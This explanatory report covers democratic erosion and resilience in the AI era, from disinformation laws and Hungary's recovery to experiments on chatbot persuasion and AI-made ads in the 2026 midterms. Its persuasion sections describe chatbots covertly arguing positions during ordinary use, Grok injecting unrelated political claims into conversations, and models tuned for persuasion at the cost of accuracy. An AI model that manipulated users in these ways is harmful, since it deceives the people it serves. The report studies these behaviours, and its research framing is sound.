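# Democratic resilience to AI: how institutions adapt and how narrow interests erode them

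## What do democratic resilience and erosion mean, and where does AI come in?

Democratic resilience is a democracy's capacity to avoid erosion, to stop it before the system breaks down, or to recover afterwards. Erosion, which political scientists also call democratic backsliding or autocratization, is the gradual weakening of elections, rights or checks on power. Artificial intelligence (AI) can contribute to erosion by shaping what voters see and believe, making citizens easier to watch and control, and concentrating influence in a few companies and officials. It can also support resilience, for instance by making it easier for people to take part in politics, and the Carnegie Endowment (2026) discusses both the benefits and the risks. AI is spreading when democracy has already declined. According to V-Dem (Varieties of Democracy) scores cited by the endowment, the average person in 2024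 had about as much democracy as in 1985.

Governments have begun to respond, but the same kind of measure can protect democracy in one country and entrench the government in another. Laws against false information are the clearest example. In May 2023 Taiwan's legislature amended its election laws to deal with deepfakes, realistic AI-made recordings or images of something that did not happen. Lin explains in *Taiwan's Election Needs a Deepfake Law That Works* (2026) that a candidate who appears in a suspect recording can ask the police to examine it. If the police confirm that it is a deepfake, the candidate can demand its removal, and online platforms have two days to comply or face a fine. In Turkey, the authorities have repeatedly used the vague wording of a disinformation law to detain and arrest journalists, according to the Committee to Protect Journalists' *Inside Turkey’s Lawfare*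 (2026).

A minister in either country could defend the law as protecting the public from lies, but the two laws work differently. In Taiwan, the affected candidate starts the process, the police answer the narrow, technical question of whether someone manipulated the recording, and the platform faces the fine. In Turkey, the state brings a charge of spreading false information, and the journalist goes into custody. Taiwan's more cautious approach has a drawback, though. Nobody has reported an election deepfake through its official procedure in three years, and Lin blames the safeguards that lawmakers added to protect free speech.

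Bradshaw, Lim and Haque (2025) found that 80 countries passed or amended laws on misinformation between 2010 and 2022. Some of these measures are hard to classify as resilience or erosion, even in Brazil, which has independent courts and an active civil society. Before the 2022 election, Brazil's Superior Electoral Court gave itself the power to order the rapid removal of false election content, suspend accounts and punish candidates. Leaver (2026), in *Elections in the Age of Information Laws*, reports that, according to a United Nations expert on free expression, judges policing social media after the vote helped contain anti-democratic content but also forced the removal of many posts, sometimes through confidential decisions that left people little chance to appeal.

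Adaptation, the protective kind of response, is a change in rules or practice that meets a new threat while keeping power contestable and accountable. Power is contestable if the government's opponents can still organize, speak and win, and accountable if somebody outside the government can find out what it did with a new power and make it stop. The text of a law can't guarantee either condition by itself, which is why CNTI's *Most “Fake News” Legislation Risks Doing More Harm Than Good* tells lawmakers to ask who oversees the rules, whether the public can see how decisions are made, and whether a law is the right tool at all. Sometimes another tool is better. Before its 2023 elections, for example, Argentina's electoral authority launched a WhatsApp chatbot that gave voters official information about how and when to vote, a measure that punished nobody.

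### Two meanings of democracy

How much harm AI seems to do to democracy depends on how we define democracy. On a narrow definition, a country is a democracy if parties compete in elections that the government can lose, and the government leaves office when it loses. On a wider definition, elections exist to serve certain values: citizens take part in public decisions or choose who makes them, they have the freedoms of thought, speech, association and assembly that make this possible, and the community can actually shape the terms on which its members live together.

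Suppose both main parties in a country use AI to write to every voter, and their efforts cancel out. On the narrow definition nothing has gone wrong, because elections are contests and each side tends to copy whatever gave the other an advantage last time. On the wider definition there may still be a loss, if voters can no longer tell whether they are arguing with a person and so give up arguing. Or suppose a company's AI assistant mediates most of what millions of people read, buy and write, under rules that the company alone sets. Even if no election result changes, people have lost some of their say over the terms on which they live together, a loss that the narrow definition leaves out.

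The wider definition also limits how much AI can help. A system that perfectly predicted what citizens want and voted on their behalf might produce popular decisions, but it would remove the participation that gives those decisions part of their worth.

If erosion means any injury to self-rule, almost any policy or business practice that somebody dislikes can seem to qualify, and values are much harder to count than changes of government. A good argument for a middle position starts from elections themselves. In *Autocratic Legalism* (2018), Kim Lane Scheppele, a Princeton scholar of constitutions, points out that a commitment to democracy has to cover the next election as well as the last one. Voters can go on choosing and removing leaders only if the country also keeps a pluralistic press, effective opposition parties, independent courts and neutral election officials. A leader who wins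 fairly and then disables these has damaged elections, even if nobody tampers with a ballot. This is why the usual definitions of erosion include rights and checks on power.

### Erosion by lawful steps

Democracies used to end abruptly, when soldiers seized power or an elected president suspended the constitution in an "executive coup," as Alberto Fujimori did in Peru in 1992. *On Democratic Backsliding* (Bermeo 2016) counts five executive coups in the 1990s, but only one in any democracy between 2000 and 2013, in Niger. Executive aggrandizement has become more common. In this process, an elected leader stays in office and slowly removes the checks on the executive one by one. Each change either goes to some kind of vote or comes by decree from a freely elected official, so the leader can present it as what the people asked for.

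Turkey is one of Bermeo's main examples. A 2010 referendum let the president name fourteen of the seventeen judges on the Constitutional Court. A 2014 law gave the justice minister control over the board that disciplines judges, and within six months more than three thousand sitting judges had lost their posts. A journalist charged under the later disinformation law has to rely for protection on courts that the government had already remade, and this matters at least as much as the wording of the offense.

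Scheppele calls the method autocratic legalism, in which a leader uses an electoral mandate and constitutional and legal change to advance an illiberal agenda. (She took the phrase from Javier Corrales's account of Venezuela, as she recalls in the IACL-AIDC Blog's *The Diseases of Constitutional Democracy*.) The concept overlaps heavily with executive aggrandizement, which describes what happens to the checks on power. Autocratic legalism adds a claim about the leader's intention, which is hard to prove early on.

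Hungary is Scheppele's archetype. In 2010 Viktor Orbán's party, Fidesz, won 53 percent of the vote and 68 percent of the seats in parliament, where a two-thirds vote was enough to amend the constitution. Orbán then enlarged the Constitutional Court, and his party chose the new judges. At the same time he opened the court to complaints from individuals, which was likely to bring a flood of new cases and a real need for more judges. Critics could not tell whether he was packing the court or helping it, and the change went through while they argued. The measure was ambiguous on its own, but its purpose became clear from the other measures of those years, when Orbán was also going after the ordinary courts, the media, the prosecutor's office, the tax authority and the election commission. Scheppele therefore tells observers to watch for a concerted and sustained attack on the institutions that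 hold a leader to account, since a single law is rarely enough evidence.

### Avoiding, halting and recovering

Researchers distinguish three kinds of democratic resilience. In onset resilience, erosion never begins, as in Switzerland or Canada. In breakdown resilience, erosion begins but stops while the country is still a democracy, as in South Korea and Slovenia. In bounce-back resilience, democracy breaks down and then returns, as in Zambia.

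Preventing democratic erosion, halting it and recovering from it require different strengths. When erosion never starts, it can be hard to tell whether the institutions were strong or were never seriously tested. Halting it usually requires people who refuse to go along, such as judges, officials, journalists and protesters. Recovery also requires a government willing to give back some of the powers it has just won. AI could affect each stage differently. For example, misleading content may help an aspiring autocrat win office, while surveillance does more of its harm later, when opponents are trying to organize.

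Hungary is now a test of democratic recovery. In April 2026 Orbán lost to Péter Magyar, whose Tisza party won 71 percent of the seats. In *Can Péter Magyar Restore Hungary's Democracy?* (2026), Scheppele describes this as an attempted "U-turn." Of 39 democracies that broke down completely at some point between 1900 and 2023 and then attempted a U-turn, 33 became democracies again. But of the democracies that made a U-turn in the last thirty years, 90 percent went through another autocratic episode within five years. The first figure can be read as proof that democracies are tough, or the second as a sign that many of these countries are simply unstable and that "resilience" is a flattering word for a temporary recovery. The second figure seems more useful for planning, because it suggests that the years after a victory are the dangerous ones.

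The two definitions of democracy also lead to different accounts of Hungary. If a democracy is a country whose government can lose an election, Orbán's defeat suggests that Hungary never quite stopped being one and that the vote halted erosion before breakdown. Scheppele, who takes captured courts and media into account, treats the Orbán years as autocracy and 2026 as the start of a recovery.

Magyar, like Orbán before him, has a majority large enough to rewrite the constitution. In June his government used it to limit prime ministers to eight years in office and applied the limit retroactively, which in practice bars Orbán from returning, as OSW's *Nowelizacja Konstytucji Węgier* (2026) reports. The limit will eventually apply to Magyar too, but its immediate effect is to exclude a leading opponent. Carothers (2026), in *How Is Hungary’s New Government Doing?*, judges that the government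 has serious democratic intentions and that the news so far is good overall. Many Hungarians support the effort, although Hanson's *Can Peter Magyar Undo Orbanism Without Repeating It?* (2026) finds analysts worried about a backlash. Constitutional repair raises the same puzzle as false-information laws.

### Three channels of strain

Besides deepfakes, the kinds of AI that matter most here are language models and AI agents. Language models learn from huge amounts of text and can write, summarize and converse. AI agents, most of which are built on a language model, use software tools to carry out multi-step tasks with limited supervision.

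These technologies strain democracies through three channels. The first is information. Models can write persuasive or misleading text, and hold conversations, at almost no cost per reader. The second is surveillance. States have long been able to collect more messages and camera footage than officials could review, which gave citizens some protection. A model can review this material, and an agent can act on what it finds. The third is concentrated influence, meaning political power that a few people or firms hold because they control money, technology or information. A handful of companies build the strongest systems, and they can spend the proceeds on politics or on capture, the steering of public policy towards their own interest. Officials can gain concentrated influence too. A leader who needs thousands of civil servants to carry out an order risks some of them refusing, but AI agents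 could do much of their work instead.

The Living Library's *AI and democracy* describes a much more detailed list, a database in which the organization Power for Democracies has collected 144 separate threats from ten earlier frameworks. A shorter list makes the connections between threats easier to see, and those connections may be the most serious danger.

Problems in the information channel give governments a reason to watch people. For example, Zambia's 2025 cyber laws, as Leaver describes them, bring back criminal defamation for online speech and also require service providers to install monitoring and interception equipment. Surveillance then harms the information channel, because people who think the state is reading their messages say less, especially journalists' sources. Concentrated influence worsens both problems. The company that answers people's questions also learns what they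 asked, so it has some power over what they believe and a store of data that a government might buy or demand. A firm with a large role in public debate also has a role in the debate about how to regulate it. None of these links is inevitable, and competition among AI providers would weaken several of them.

Experts on AI take two of these dangers, false information and the centralization of power, very seriously. Both ranked among the five most severe of the 24 risks that 272 experts rated for *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026). The ratings covered the next five years and were made in three rounds, between which the experts could read one another's reasons and change their answers. Even assuming that governments and companies had taken practical countermeasures, the experts gave power centralization more than a 10 percent chance of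 catastrophe. Four other risks also passed that threshold, but false information did not. These numbers are opinions, and "catastrophe" here covers mass death and huge financial losses as well as the collapse of democracy. Still, the panel seems to regard concentrated power as harder to fix than false information.

### Attack from outside and erosion from within

Some threats come from people who hold no power in the country they are attacking, as in China's influence operations against Taiwan or a foreign cyberattack on a voter register. Others come from those who already hold power. These are mainly elected governments, but on the wider view of democracy they also include companies that the public and the state have come to depend on. Bermeo's definition of backsliding excludes these companies because it requires the state to lead. That is reasonable for a study of coups and presidents,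 but too narrow for AI, where much of the power is private.

The distinction matters because the remedies conflict. A democracy under outside attack generally wants its government to be able to act fast, which may mean taking down content, tracing accounts and keeping some methods secret. All of these powers are dangerous when the government itself is eroding democracy, and the protections then are delay, publicity and courts that can block its actions. A country facing both threats at once therefore cannot protect itself simply by making its government stronger or weaker.

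Governments also use powers for purposes the legislature did not intend when granting them. International IDEA lists emergency and anti-terrorism laws among the means governments have used to restrict expression and association, and gives Turkey after the 2016 coup attempt as one example. Nigeria introduced its Cybercrimes Act in 2015 to deal with online fraud and digital attacks. Leaver writes that the authorities have since used its cyberstalking provisions to investigate, arrest and detain journalists, activists and political commentators.

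## Can conversation with an AI change how people vote?

In experiments, talking with a chatbot for about ten minutes regularly moves people's political opinions by several points on a 100-point scale, and sometimes by more than ten. The effect on elections is probably much smaller, because few people choose to argue about politics with a chatbot and most of the persuasion wears off.

### What makes a chatbot persuasive

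The largest of these experiments, *The levers of political persuasion with conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, *Science*, December 2025), had 76,977 adults in the UK talk with one of 19 language models. The researchers instructed each model to persuade the participant to adopt a stance on one of 707 political issues. Participants rated their agreement with the stance from 0 to 100 before and after, and the researchers compared them with a control group that had no persuasive conversation. Averaged across versions of the treatment, the conversations moved opinion by 9.4 points, and by 15.2 points among people who initially disagreed.

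Conversation seems to persuade people more than a written message does. A 200-word message by OpenAI's GPT-4o moved opinion by 6.1 points, while a conversation with the same model moved it by about 9. *Testing theories of political persuasion using AI* (Argyle, Busby and colleagues, 2025) had found no clear gain from interaction, but that study was smaller and could more easily have missed a difference of this size.

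The *Science* team also varied the models and their instructions. Post-training, the further training that developers give a model after its initial learning from text, affected persuasiveness most. Two versions of GPT-4o with different post-training but no other differences differed by 3.5 points. The researchers also did their own post-training, building a second model that scored a dozen or more possible replies at each turn and picked the one it predicted would shift opinion most. This made open models, which anyone can download, 2.3 points more persuasive, but commercial models only 0.6 points more persuasive.

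Telling a model to rely on facts and evidence made it 2.3 points more persuasive than telling it to be as persuasive as possible. A model trained with ten times as much computing power was about 1.6 points more persuasive. Giving the model personal information about the participant added only 0.4 points, the smallest of these three effects. Worries about digital campaigning have often centered on this kind of personalization, known as microtargeting, in which a campaign tailors messages to each voter's profile.

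The largest gains in persuasiveness come from training, and a company that controls a leading model can train it in ways that outsiders can't inspect, which could concentrate influence. But the reply-scoring method also made an open model small enough to run on a laptop at least as persuasive as the August 2024 version of GPT-4o. Safeguards at the big companies therefore wouldn't stop others from using persuasive AI.

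### More claims, less accuracy

The most persuasive conversations contained many checkable claims. Each additional claim was associated with about 0.3 points more persuasion, and the number of claims accounted for 44 percent of the variation in effect between the experimental conditions. Models persuaded people less when they reframed an issue in moral terms or imitated deep canvassing (patiently listening and exchanging experiences) than when they used no psychological technique.

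The changes that made models more persuasive generally made them less accurate. Fact-checking rated 81 percent of claims as accurate overall, but for the March 2025 version of GPT-4o the figure fell from 78 to 62 percent when it was told to use facts and evidence. Hackenburg and colleagues estimated that combining the most persuasive model, instructions and training would raise the effect to 15.9 points, or 26.1 among people who initially disagreed, and that 30 percent of the claims would be inaccurate, compared with 16 percent on average.

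The false claims don't seem to be what persuades people. When the researchers told one model to make things up, it produced more false claims but didn't change more minds. David Rand, a senior author of the study, told Science News that "it's not like lies are more compelling than truth" (*Chatbots spewing facts, and falsehoods, can sway voters*). He suspects that a model pushed to supply more and more facts eventually runs out of true ones (Waldron, 2026, *AI chatbots can effectively sway voters*).

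Despite the trade-off, developers could probably make models more accurate without making them much less persuasive. When the team trained open models on transcripts of successful conversations, the share of accurate claims rose by almost 5 percentage points and persuasiveness hardly changed.

### Candidates and stated votes

People may hold their views of presidential candidates more firmly than their views on the 707 policy questions. *Persuading voters using human–artificial intelligence dialogues* (Lin, Czarnek and colleagues, 2025), the companion study in *Nature*, tested whether a chatbot could change candidate preferences before the 2024 US presidential election and the 2025 national elections in Canada and Poland. Each participant talked with a chatbot that argued for one of the two leading candidates.

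Among more than 2,300 Americans, the chatbot arguing for Kamala Harris moved likely Trump voters 3.9 points towards Harris on a 100-point scale, and the chatbot arguing for Donald Trump moved likely Harris voters 1.5 points towards Trump. Among 1,530 Canadians and 2,118 Poles, opposing voters shifted by about 10 points. The effect may have been smaller in the US because Americans already knew more about their candidates. Earlier research cited in the *Science* paper found that voters are easier to persuade about candidates they know less about.

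The researchers also asked participants how they would vote if the election were that day. Stated votes differed between people who had talked with one candidate's chatbot and people who had talked with the other's by 2 to 3 points in the United States, 8 to 10 in Canada and 6 to 9 in Poland. These gaps overstate what one side could achieve alone, because the two chatbots argued for opposing candidates. The chatbot for Mark Carney, the Canadian Liberal leader, raised his stated vote by 5 points from participants' answers before the conversation, compared with a gap of 8 points between the two groups. The before-and-after increases for Harris and Trump were about 2 and 1.4 points.

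In all three countries, chatbots promoting right-leaning candidates made more inaccurate claims than those promoting left-leaning candidates. Vargiu and Nai (2025) suggest in *AI chatbots can persuade voters* that AI persuasion can exploit imbalances in the models' knowledge. If so, two campaigns that give the same model the same instructions may mislead voters to different degrees, even if neither plans it.

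Waldron reports that the 3.9-point shift was roughly four times the effect of traditional advertisements in tests during the 2016 and 2020 elections. In *A Framework to Assess the Persuasion Risks Large Language Model Chatbots Pose*, Chen, Kalla and colleagues (2025) tested a chatbot against other political messages in the same experiments and found no advantage for the chatbot. In one experiment, a chatbot conversation and a three-minute video of a teacher each raised support for giving undocumented immigrants cheaper college tuition by about 13 points, of which about 5 remained five weeks later. In the other, real campaign advertisements of 30 to 60 seconds did about as well as the chatbot on three issues.

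One explanation is that advertisements also persuade people who have to watch them, and seem weak in real campaigns partly because most viewers aren't paying attention. But Chen and colleagues based their chatbot's instructions largely on canvassing techniques, which did poorly in the *Science* experiments. The chatbot might have beaten the advertisements if it had been told to present many facts.

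### From opinions to actions

A changed opinion matters to an election only if the person acts on it. In *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions*, Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues (2026) asked nearly 15,000 adults in the UK to sign real petitions on subjects such as nuclear disarmament and democratic reform, using their names and email addresses. Compared with talking to an AI about something neutral, persuasive conversations with an AI raised the share who signed by 12.8 percentage points in the first study and 19.7 in the second.

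The chatbots that changed the most opinions weren't the ones that collected the most signatures. Those instructed to supply facts about the issue were among the best at changing opinions but the worst at collecting signatures, with a gain of 16.2 points. Those instructed to use a mixture of techniques, including appeals to emotion and help with planning the next step, gained 23.7 points. The researchers found no correlation between effects on opinions and effects on signatures, but with only 15 conditions in one study and 8 in the other, they could easily have missed a moderate one. It seems safer to conclude that changes in opinion predict changes in behavior poorly than that the two are unrelated.

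The effects also fell on different people, with opinions changing mainly among those who didn't yet support the cause and signatures coming mainly from those who already did. This suggests that AI might affect elections more by getting a party's supporters to vote than by converting its opponents. In the US part of the *Nature* study, the chatbots did make a candidate's supporters say they were slightly more likely to vote. But the petition result may not carry over to voting, because signing takes a minute while the participant is already at a screen, and an election may be weeks away.

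### AI against expert persuaders

Campaigns already employ people to persuade voters, so it is also useful to compare AI with skilled humans. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) reports a study in which 6,923 people held almost 19,000 text conversations with an AI or a human, without being told which. The human persuaders included ordinary online workers, the best performers in a persuasion tournament, professional canvassers, and 56 elite debaters, four of them world champions. They could win bonuses of up to £1,000.

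The debaters moved opinion by 8.3 points relative to a neutral conversation. The AI moved it 4.6 points more than the debaters did and 5.9 points more than the canvassers did. The debaters then spent about eight hours with a coaching tool that let them practice against the AI and see what it would have written in their place. They improved slightly, but the AI was still 4.1 points ahead.

Speed and volume seem to explain most of the AI's advantage. The AI wrote 294 words per reply almost instantly, while the debaters wrote 54 words and took about a minute and a half. When the researchers slowed the AI down and shortened its messages to match, it made about 12 checkable claims per conversation instead of 37, and did no better than the coached debaters. The experiment also barred the humans from pasting in prepared text, which a campaign volunteer might do, so the gap could be smaller in practice.

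Participants were bad at noticing false claims. Whether they felt that a persuader had lied or made things up was almost unrelated to how often the persuader was wrong. This makes the loss of accuracy in the *Science* experiments more worrying, because a campaign whose chatbot misleads people is unlikely to lose their trust during the conversation.

### Eight weeks of ordinary use

In all of these experiments, researchers recruited people for a persuasive conversation. A different fear is that a company could quietly instruct its popular chatbot to favor one side. In May 2025, for example, Grok, the chatbot from Elon Musk's company xAI, began bringing up a supposed "white genocide" in South Africa in conversations about baseball and other unrelated subjects.

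Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026), in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, built their own chatbot to test a subtler form of persuasion. Registered voters from three US states used it for four weeks, and the researchers then randomly assigned 3,160 of them to groups. For the next eight weeks, one group's chatbot argued against the user's view of universal basic income (regular cash payments to everyone) whenever the subject fitted naturally into a conversation. The other groups used an ordinary version. At the end, some of the ordinary-version users had a single, openly persuasive conversation about basic income.

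Eight weeks of stealth persuasion moved opinion by 0.034 standard deviations (a measure of how widely opinions vary). The single open conversation moved it by 0.36, about ten times as much. On a yes-or-no question about paying every adult $1,500 a month, stealth persuasion shifted answers by 1 point, too little to distinguish from zero, while the open conversation shifted them by 21 points. Users in the stealth group were also slightly more likely to find the chatbot biased, and less willing to keep using it or recommend it. A company that tried this would risk losing customers for a small political effect.

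### Why the field result is so much smaller

The study's best feature is that it measured both effects in the same pool of people. Similar people changed their minds readily when the chatbot argued openly, and both models the platform used were highly persuasive in a separate test, so neither stubborn participants nor weak models can explain the weak result.

Lack of exposure explains part of the difference, and the study's design can test this fairly well. Basic income came up in only about 3.4 percent of the stealth group's conversations, and 40 percent of the group never encountered it, even after the researchers added features to the platform to encourage talk about the economy. Velez and colleagues estimate that the argument had an effect of 0.068 standard deviations on people who received it. Accounting for exposure roughly doubles the estimated effect but still leaves a fivefold gap.

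Much of the remaining gap may come from attention. In a stealth conversation, the sentences that named basic income typically ran to 54 words, in the middle of a discussion of something else. The open conversation used 212 words and stayed on the subject. More frequent mentions didn't seem to help. Users whose habits gave the chatbot the most openings had more than twice as many persuasive conversations as those with the fewest, but were no more persuaded. In an earlier trial on the same platform, the researchers paid users to discuss social media with a chatbot that had similar instructions to favor it, and the effect was 0.168 standard deviations. But the open and stealth conversations differed in length, focus and frankness, so the main experiment can't show how much each mattered.

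The design is less suited to showing whether the effect fades over time. The researchers measured the effect of the open conversation immediately, whereas a stealth user might have read the argument weeks earlier. The stealth effect was larger, at 0.099, among users who had an opening for the subject in the last 24 hours, which is consistent with fading. But these users weren't a random group, and Velez and colleagues warn against treating the difference as causal. They had planned another survey four weeks later but dropped it because the first effect was so small.

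Other experiments measured how long the effect lasts. In the *Science* study, 36 to 42 percent of the effect of talking with GPT-4o remained after a month, and about a third remained in the *Nature* study. In the contest with human experts, the AI's effect fell from 12.9 points to 1.9 after five to ten months, and the humans' effect fell from 7.3 to 0.4, which was no longer detectable.

The field study didn't vary competing messages, and hardly anybody was campaigning against basic income while the participants used the chatbot. In an election, voters hear from both sides, and each side may accuse the chatbot of bias, which could make it less persuasive. In *Perceived political bias in large language models reduces persuasive abilities* (DiGiuseppe and Robison, 2026), ChatGPT argued for the consensus view of economists and changed fewer minds when people perceived it as politically biased.

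Whether a change in attitude leads people to vote differently also remains untested. Basic income wasn't on the ballot, and survey answers about it had no consequences for respondents. Velez and colleagues chose the issue because opinions on it should be easy to change, and they expect smaller effects in a prominent election.

### From persuasion to votes

A calculation shows how a large effect in an experiment can become a small one in an election. Suppose a conversation shifts voting by 10 points, reaches 5 percent of voters, and 20 percent of its effect lasts until election day. Multiplying the three gives an overall shift of 0.1 points, or 10,000 votes out of 10 million, which would decide only a very close race. These numbers are illustrative, as are those in the table below, which changes one of them at a time.

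| What changes | Effect of a conversation | Voters reached | Effect surviving | Overall shift |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting example | 10 points | 5% | 20% | 0.10 points |
| Weak persuasion, as in the US candidate study | 2 points | 5% | 20% | 0.02 points |
| The most persuasive combination in the *Science* study | 16 points | 5% | 20% | 0.16 points |
| Reach as low as a paid online recruitment campaign | 10 points | 0.9% | 20% | 0.02 points |
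| Half of all voters reached | 10 points | 50% | 20% | 1.00 points |
| Conversation five to ten months before the vote | 10 points | 5% | 14% | 0.07 points |
| Conversation a month before the vote | 10 points | 5% | 40% | 0.20 points |

Doubling any of the three numbers doubles the result, but reach is by far the most uncertain. It varies more than fiftyfold in the table, compared with eightfold for persuasion and threefold for survival. A campaign can limit decay by waiting until the last week before the election, but it can't easily get people to talk to an AI.

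The low figure for reach comes from Chen and colleagues, who advertised on Meta's platforms and offered people $1 to talk with a chatbot. Of the 8,253 people who saw the advertisement, only 73 wrote at least two messages. The researchers estimate that if the same method reached 130 million American adults, it would win about 57,000 votes, or roughly 0.04 percent of that audience.

Chen and colleagues also estimate that winning a vote costs $48 to $74 with a chatbot and $100 with video advertisements. The chatbot's lower cost depends on unequal assumptions about how well each method would work outside the experiment. They assumed that the chatbot would work just as well in real life, but that advertisements would work only 1 percent as well, which was the lowest guess among 12 experts. At the experts' median guess of 14 percent, a vote won through advertising would cost about $7.

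Voters might also start these conversations themselves, though so far they rarely do, at least with Claude, Anthropic's chatbot. Velez and colleagues cite company figures for the last week of September 2026, when about 0.5 percent of US conversations concerned elections or voting and about 0.01 percent included a request for a voting recommendation. These figures don't measure the reach of AI-made advertisements or AI swarms (networks of fake accounts that coordinate with one another), which don't depend on a voter agreeing to talk.

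High reach and strong persuasion are hard to combine. A popular assistant could reach half the electorate, but people would notice if it argued openly for a candidate. If it were as restrained as the chatbot in the field study, the average shift among its users might be about 1 point, including those who never saw the argument. If 30 percent of voters used it, the shift among all voters would be 0.3 points, three times the starting example. But the true effect in the study could plausibly have been anywhere from slightly negative to almost 4 points, and votes are probably harder to change than opinions on basic income.

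Simon argues in *AI is persuasive, but that's not the real problem for democracy* that AI is unlikely to change election results significantly in the near future, and on balance the evidence fits this view. Rival campaigns with similar chatbots would also cancel out some of each other's gains. As Hackenburg and colleagues point out in their study of expert persuaders, the companies that supply the models differ from campaigns because they can decide which positions their models will argue for. A campaign on the other side may have no equally good model to respond with.

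### AI companions

AI companions, chatbots that people use for friendship, romance or emotional support, might have a stronger effect on votes. A companion can learn what its user cares about and return to a subject many times, which could offset the fading of persuasive effects over time. Its user may also trust it more than they would a stranger and be less willing to leave it, so the threat of losing customers would restrain the company less. The user could be open to manipulation in a way that someone asking for a recipe isn't. For instance, a companion might present a political choice as a matter of loyalty or shared values, without making much of an argument.

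None of the experiments above used an established companion. The eight-week field study comes closest, because its users had time to get to know the chatbot. Their average trust in it rose from 3.27 to 3.42 on a five-point scale during the first four weeks. The stealth effect was later 0.060 standard deviations among users who trusted the chatbot and 0.021 among those who didn't. This difference fits the companion theory but could easily be chance. The weekly surveys also showed no clear sign that persuasion built up over time.

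A general assistant that people use for a few months, partly because researchers pay them, is a poor proxy for a companion that someone has confided in for years. Chen and colleagues expect chatbots to become more persuasive as users come to trust them and grow attached to them, but didn't test this. In the contest with expert persuaders, participants were all talking to strangers. Hackenburg and colleagues note that messages within existing relationships can be unusually effective, and call for research on whether repeated conversations sustain or compound the effects.

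The petition results suggest that companions might have more influence on whether people vote than on whom they vote for. Reminding a sympathetic user to vote and helping them plan the trip takes less persuasion than changing their party preference. Researchers could test this by randomly varying whether established companions encourage consenting users to vote, then checking public turnout records.

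## Have deepfakes and networks of fake accounts damaged elections?

Nobody has shown that deepfakes or networks of fake accounts changed the result of a national election. But they have humiliated candidates, led officials to issue corrections, and made it easier for politicians to dismiss genuine recordings. The largest test so far was the 2026 US midterm elections, when campaigns used AI-made advertising heavily for the first time.

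### Counting the advertisements

Political groups spent $187 million to show AI-made advertisements in the 2026 midterms, and about 90 percent of the advertisements came from Republican-affiliated groups (Deck, *Political campaigns spent $187 million promoting AI-generated ads in the 2026 midterms*, 2026). Such advertisements cost little to make, which was part of their appeal to the Republicans interviewed for Axios' *GOP campaigns go all-in on AI* (2026).

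The best public record of how this spending grew comes from a group of academics who track political advertising. They searched for advertisements with an AI disclaimer, followed news reports, and watched for deepfakes and other signs of AI in the advertisements they were already collecting. Then they added up spending estimates from AdImpact, a commercial tracking firm. They published their first results in May in the Wesleyan Media Project's *Cycle-to-date Total Approaches $2 Billion* (2026) and an update in September in *Majority of Ads and Spending Are Pro-Republican* (2026). The October figures come from Greenwood's *Political Advertisers Have Spent At Least $137 Million on AI-Generated Ads* (2026) and Rogelberg's *Political campaigns have poured $137 million on AI-made ads* (2026).

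| Date of count | Advertisements found | Estimated spending | Share with no AI disclaimer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Late May 2026 | 33 | $19.7 million | 52% |
| Early September 2026 | 164 | just under $80 million | 69% |
| Mid-October 2026 | 220 | at least $137 million | over 70% |

All of these are undercounts, because no federal rule requires campaigns to label AI content and state laws differ (Franz and Ridout 2026, *We’ve tracked $80M of spending on almost 170 AI‑generated political ads*). The trackers easily spotted a video of a Republican candidate in Maine holding a pile of cash while Barack Obama patted him on the back, but they probably missed many advertisements in which AI only touched up a background. But an advertisement's full cost is counted even if AI made only a small part of it, so $187 million isn't what campaigns spent on deceiving people.

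The fall in disclosure is also smaller than it looks, because some of the later rise in unlabeled advertisements probably came from a more thorough search. In May the team relied mainly on disclaimers and news reports, and its own coders had barely started work. Searching for disclaimers favors advertisements that have them.

According to Deck's summary, spending was also more than 3,000 times the 2024 level, which implies that the 2024 total was at most about $62,000. But campaigns also used AI in 2024 in ways that a count of advertisements would miss. The Social Science Research Council describes, for example, chatbot versions of three presidential candidates and an AI that phoned voters. Even in 2026, AI-made advertisements accounted for under 2 percent of spending on campaign advertising, which AdImpact put at more than $10 billion by late October, according to *Political ads made with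 AI break into the midterms campaign* (Dale Leal, 2026).

Republican or conservative sponsors accounted for 70 percent of the advertisements in May and 80 percent by September. Showy deepfakes are easier to find than discreet editing, so the counts could exaggerate the gap between the parties if Democrats used AI more quietly, but the gap seems too big for that to be the only explanation. FiftyPlusOne's *AI campaign ads are becoming more common* suggests that Donald Trump's fondness for AI images gave Republican candidates a kind of permission to use AI too.

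### Did the advertisements move voters?

The best-known example came from Texas, where the Republican Ken Paxton was running for the Senate against James Talarico. Paxton's campaign released a video in which an AI-made Talarico sits at a desk and rewrites the Book of Genesis so that God is nonbinary. Dale Leal notes that the words drew on real remarks by Talarico, and that a notice about AI appeared after 20 seconds. The video was one of six AI-made ads mocking Talarico that PolitiFact discussed.

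Talarico beat Paxton, becoming the first Democrat elected to the Senate from Texas since 1988 (McFall, 2026, *The 5 worst campaigns of the 2026 midterms*). NPR reported in November that AI-made advertisements hadn't swayed voters, but Paxton's defeat is weak evidence for that. The president's party usually loses seats in a midterm, and in 2026 the Democrats did much better than expected across the country. Republicans ran most of the AI-made advertisements, so the heaviest users of AI would have done badly whether the advertisements helped, hurt or did nothing, and Paxton might have lost by more without them.

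Six months earlier, Thomas Massie, a Republican congressman from Kentucky, lost his primary after facing an AI-made advertisement that showed him in a three-way romance with two Democratic congresswomen, Ilhan Omar and Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez. According to the Washington Examiner's *AI deepfake ads invade midterm election campaigns*, the advertisement opened with a notice that it was satirical and made with AI. Massie's defeat does not show that deepfakes work, because his opponent had Trump's endorsement and the race attracted $33 million of advertising. Nor does Paxton's defeat show that they fail. In the Texas Republican primary, both Paxton and the incumbent, John Cornyn, used AI, so a candidate who used it was likely to win whatever its effect.

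A good test would be to show an AI-made advertisement in some randomly chosen areas and a conventional one with the same message in others, then compare the votes. Without such a test, the most reasonable guess is that a deepfake advertisement works about as well as other attack advertisements, which usually don't work very well.

Some campaign operatives told Axios that most voters can spot a fake and may decide that the people behind it are dishonest. Other strategists thought the fake advertisements were effective, and research suggests that a disclaimer doesn't stop a false advertisement from persuading people, as The Express Tribune (2026) reported. Both groups could be right about different advertisements. A viewer could come away liking Massie less without believing that he dated two Democrats, and experts interviewed by Walker (2026), in *AI is making it harder to trust your own eyes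 this election*, warned that fakes leave negative feelings behind.

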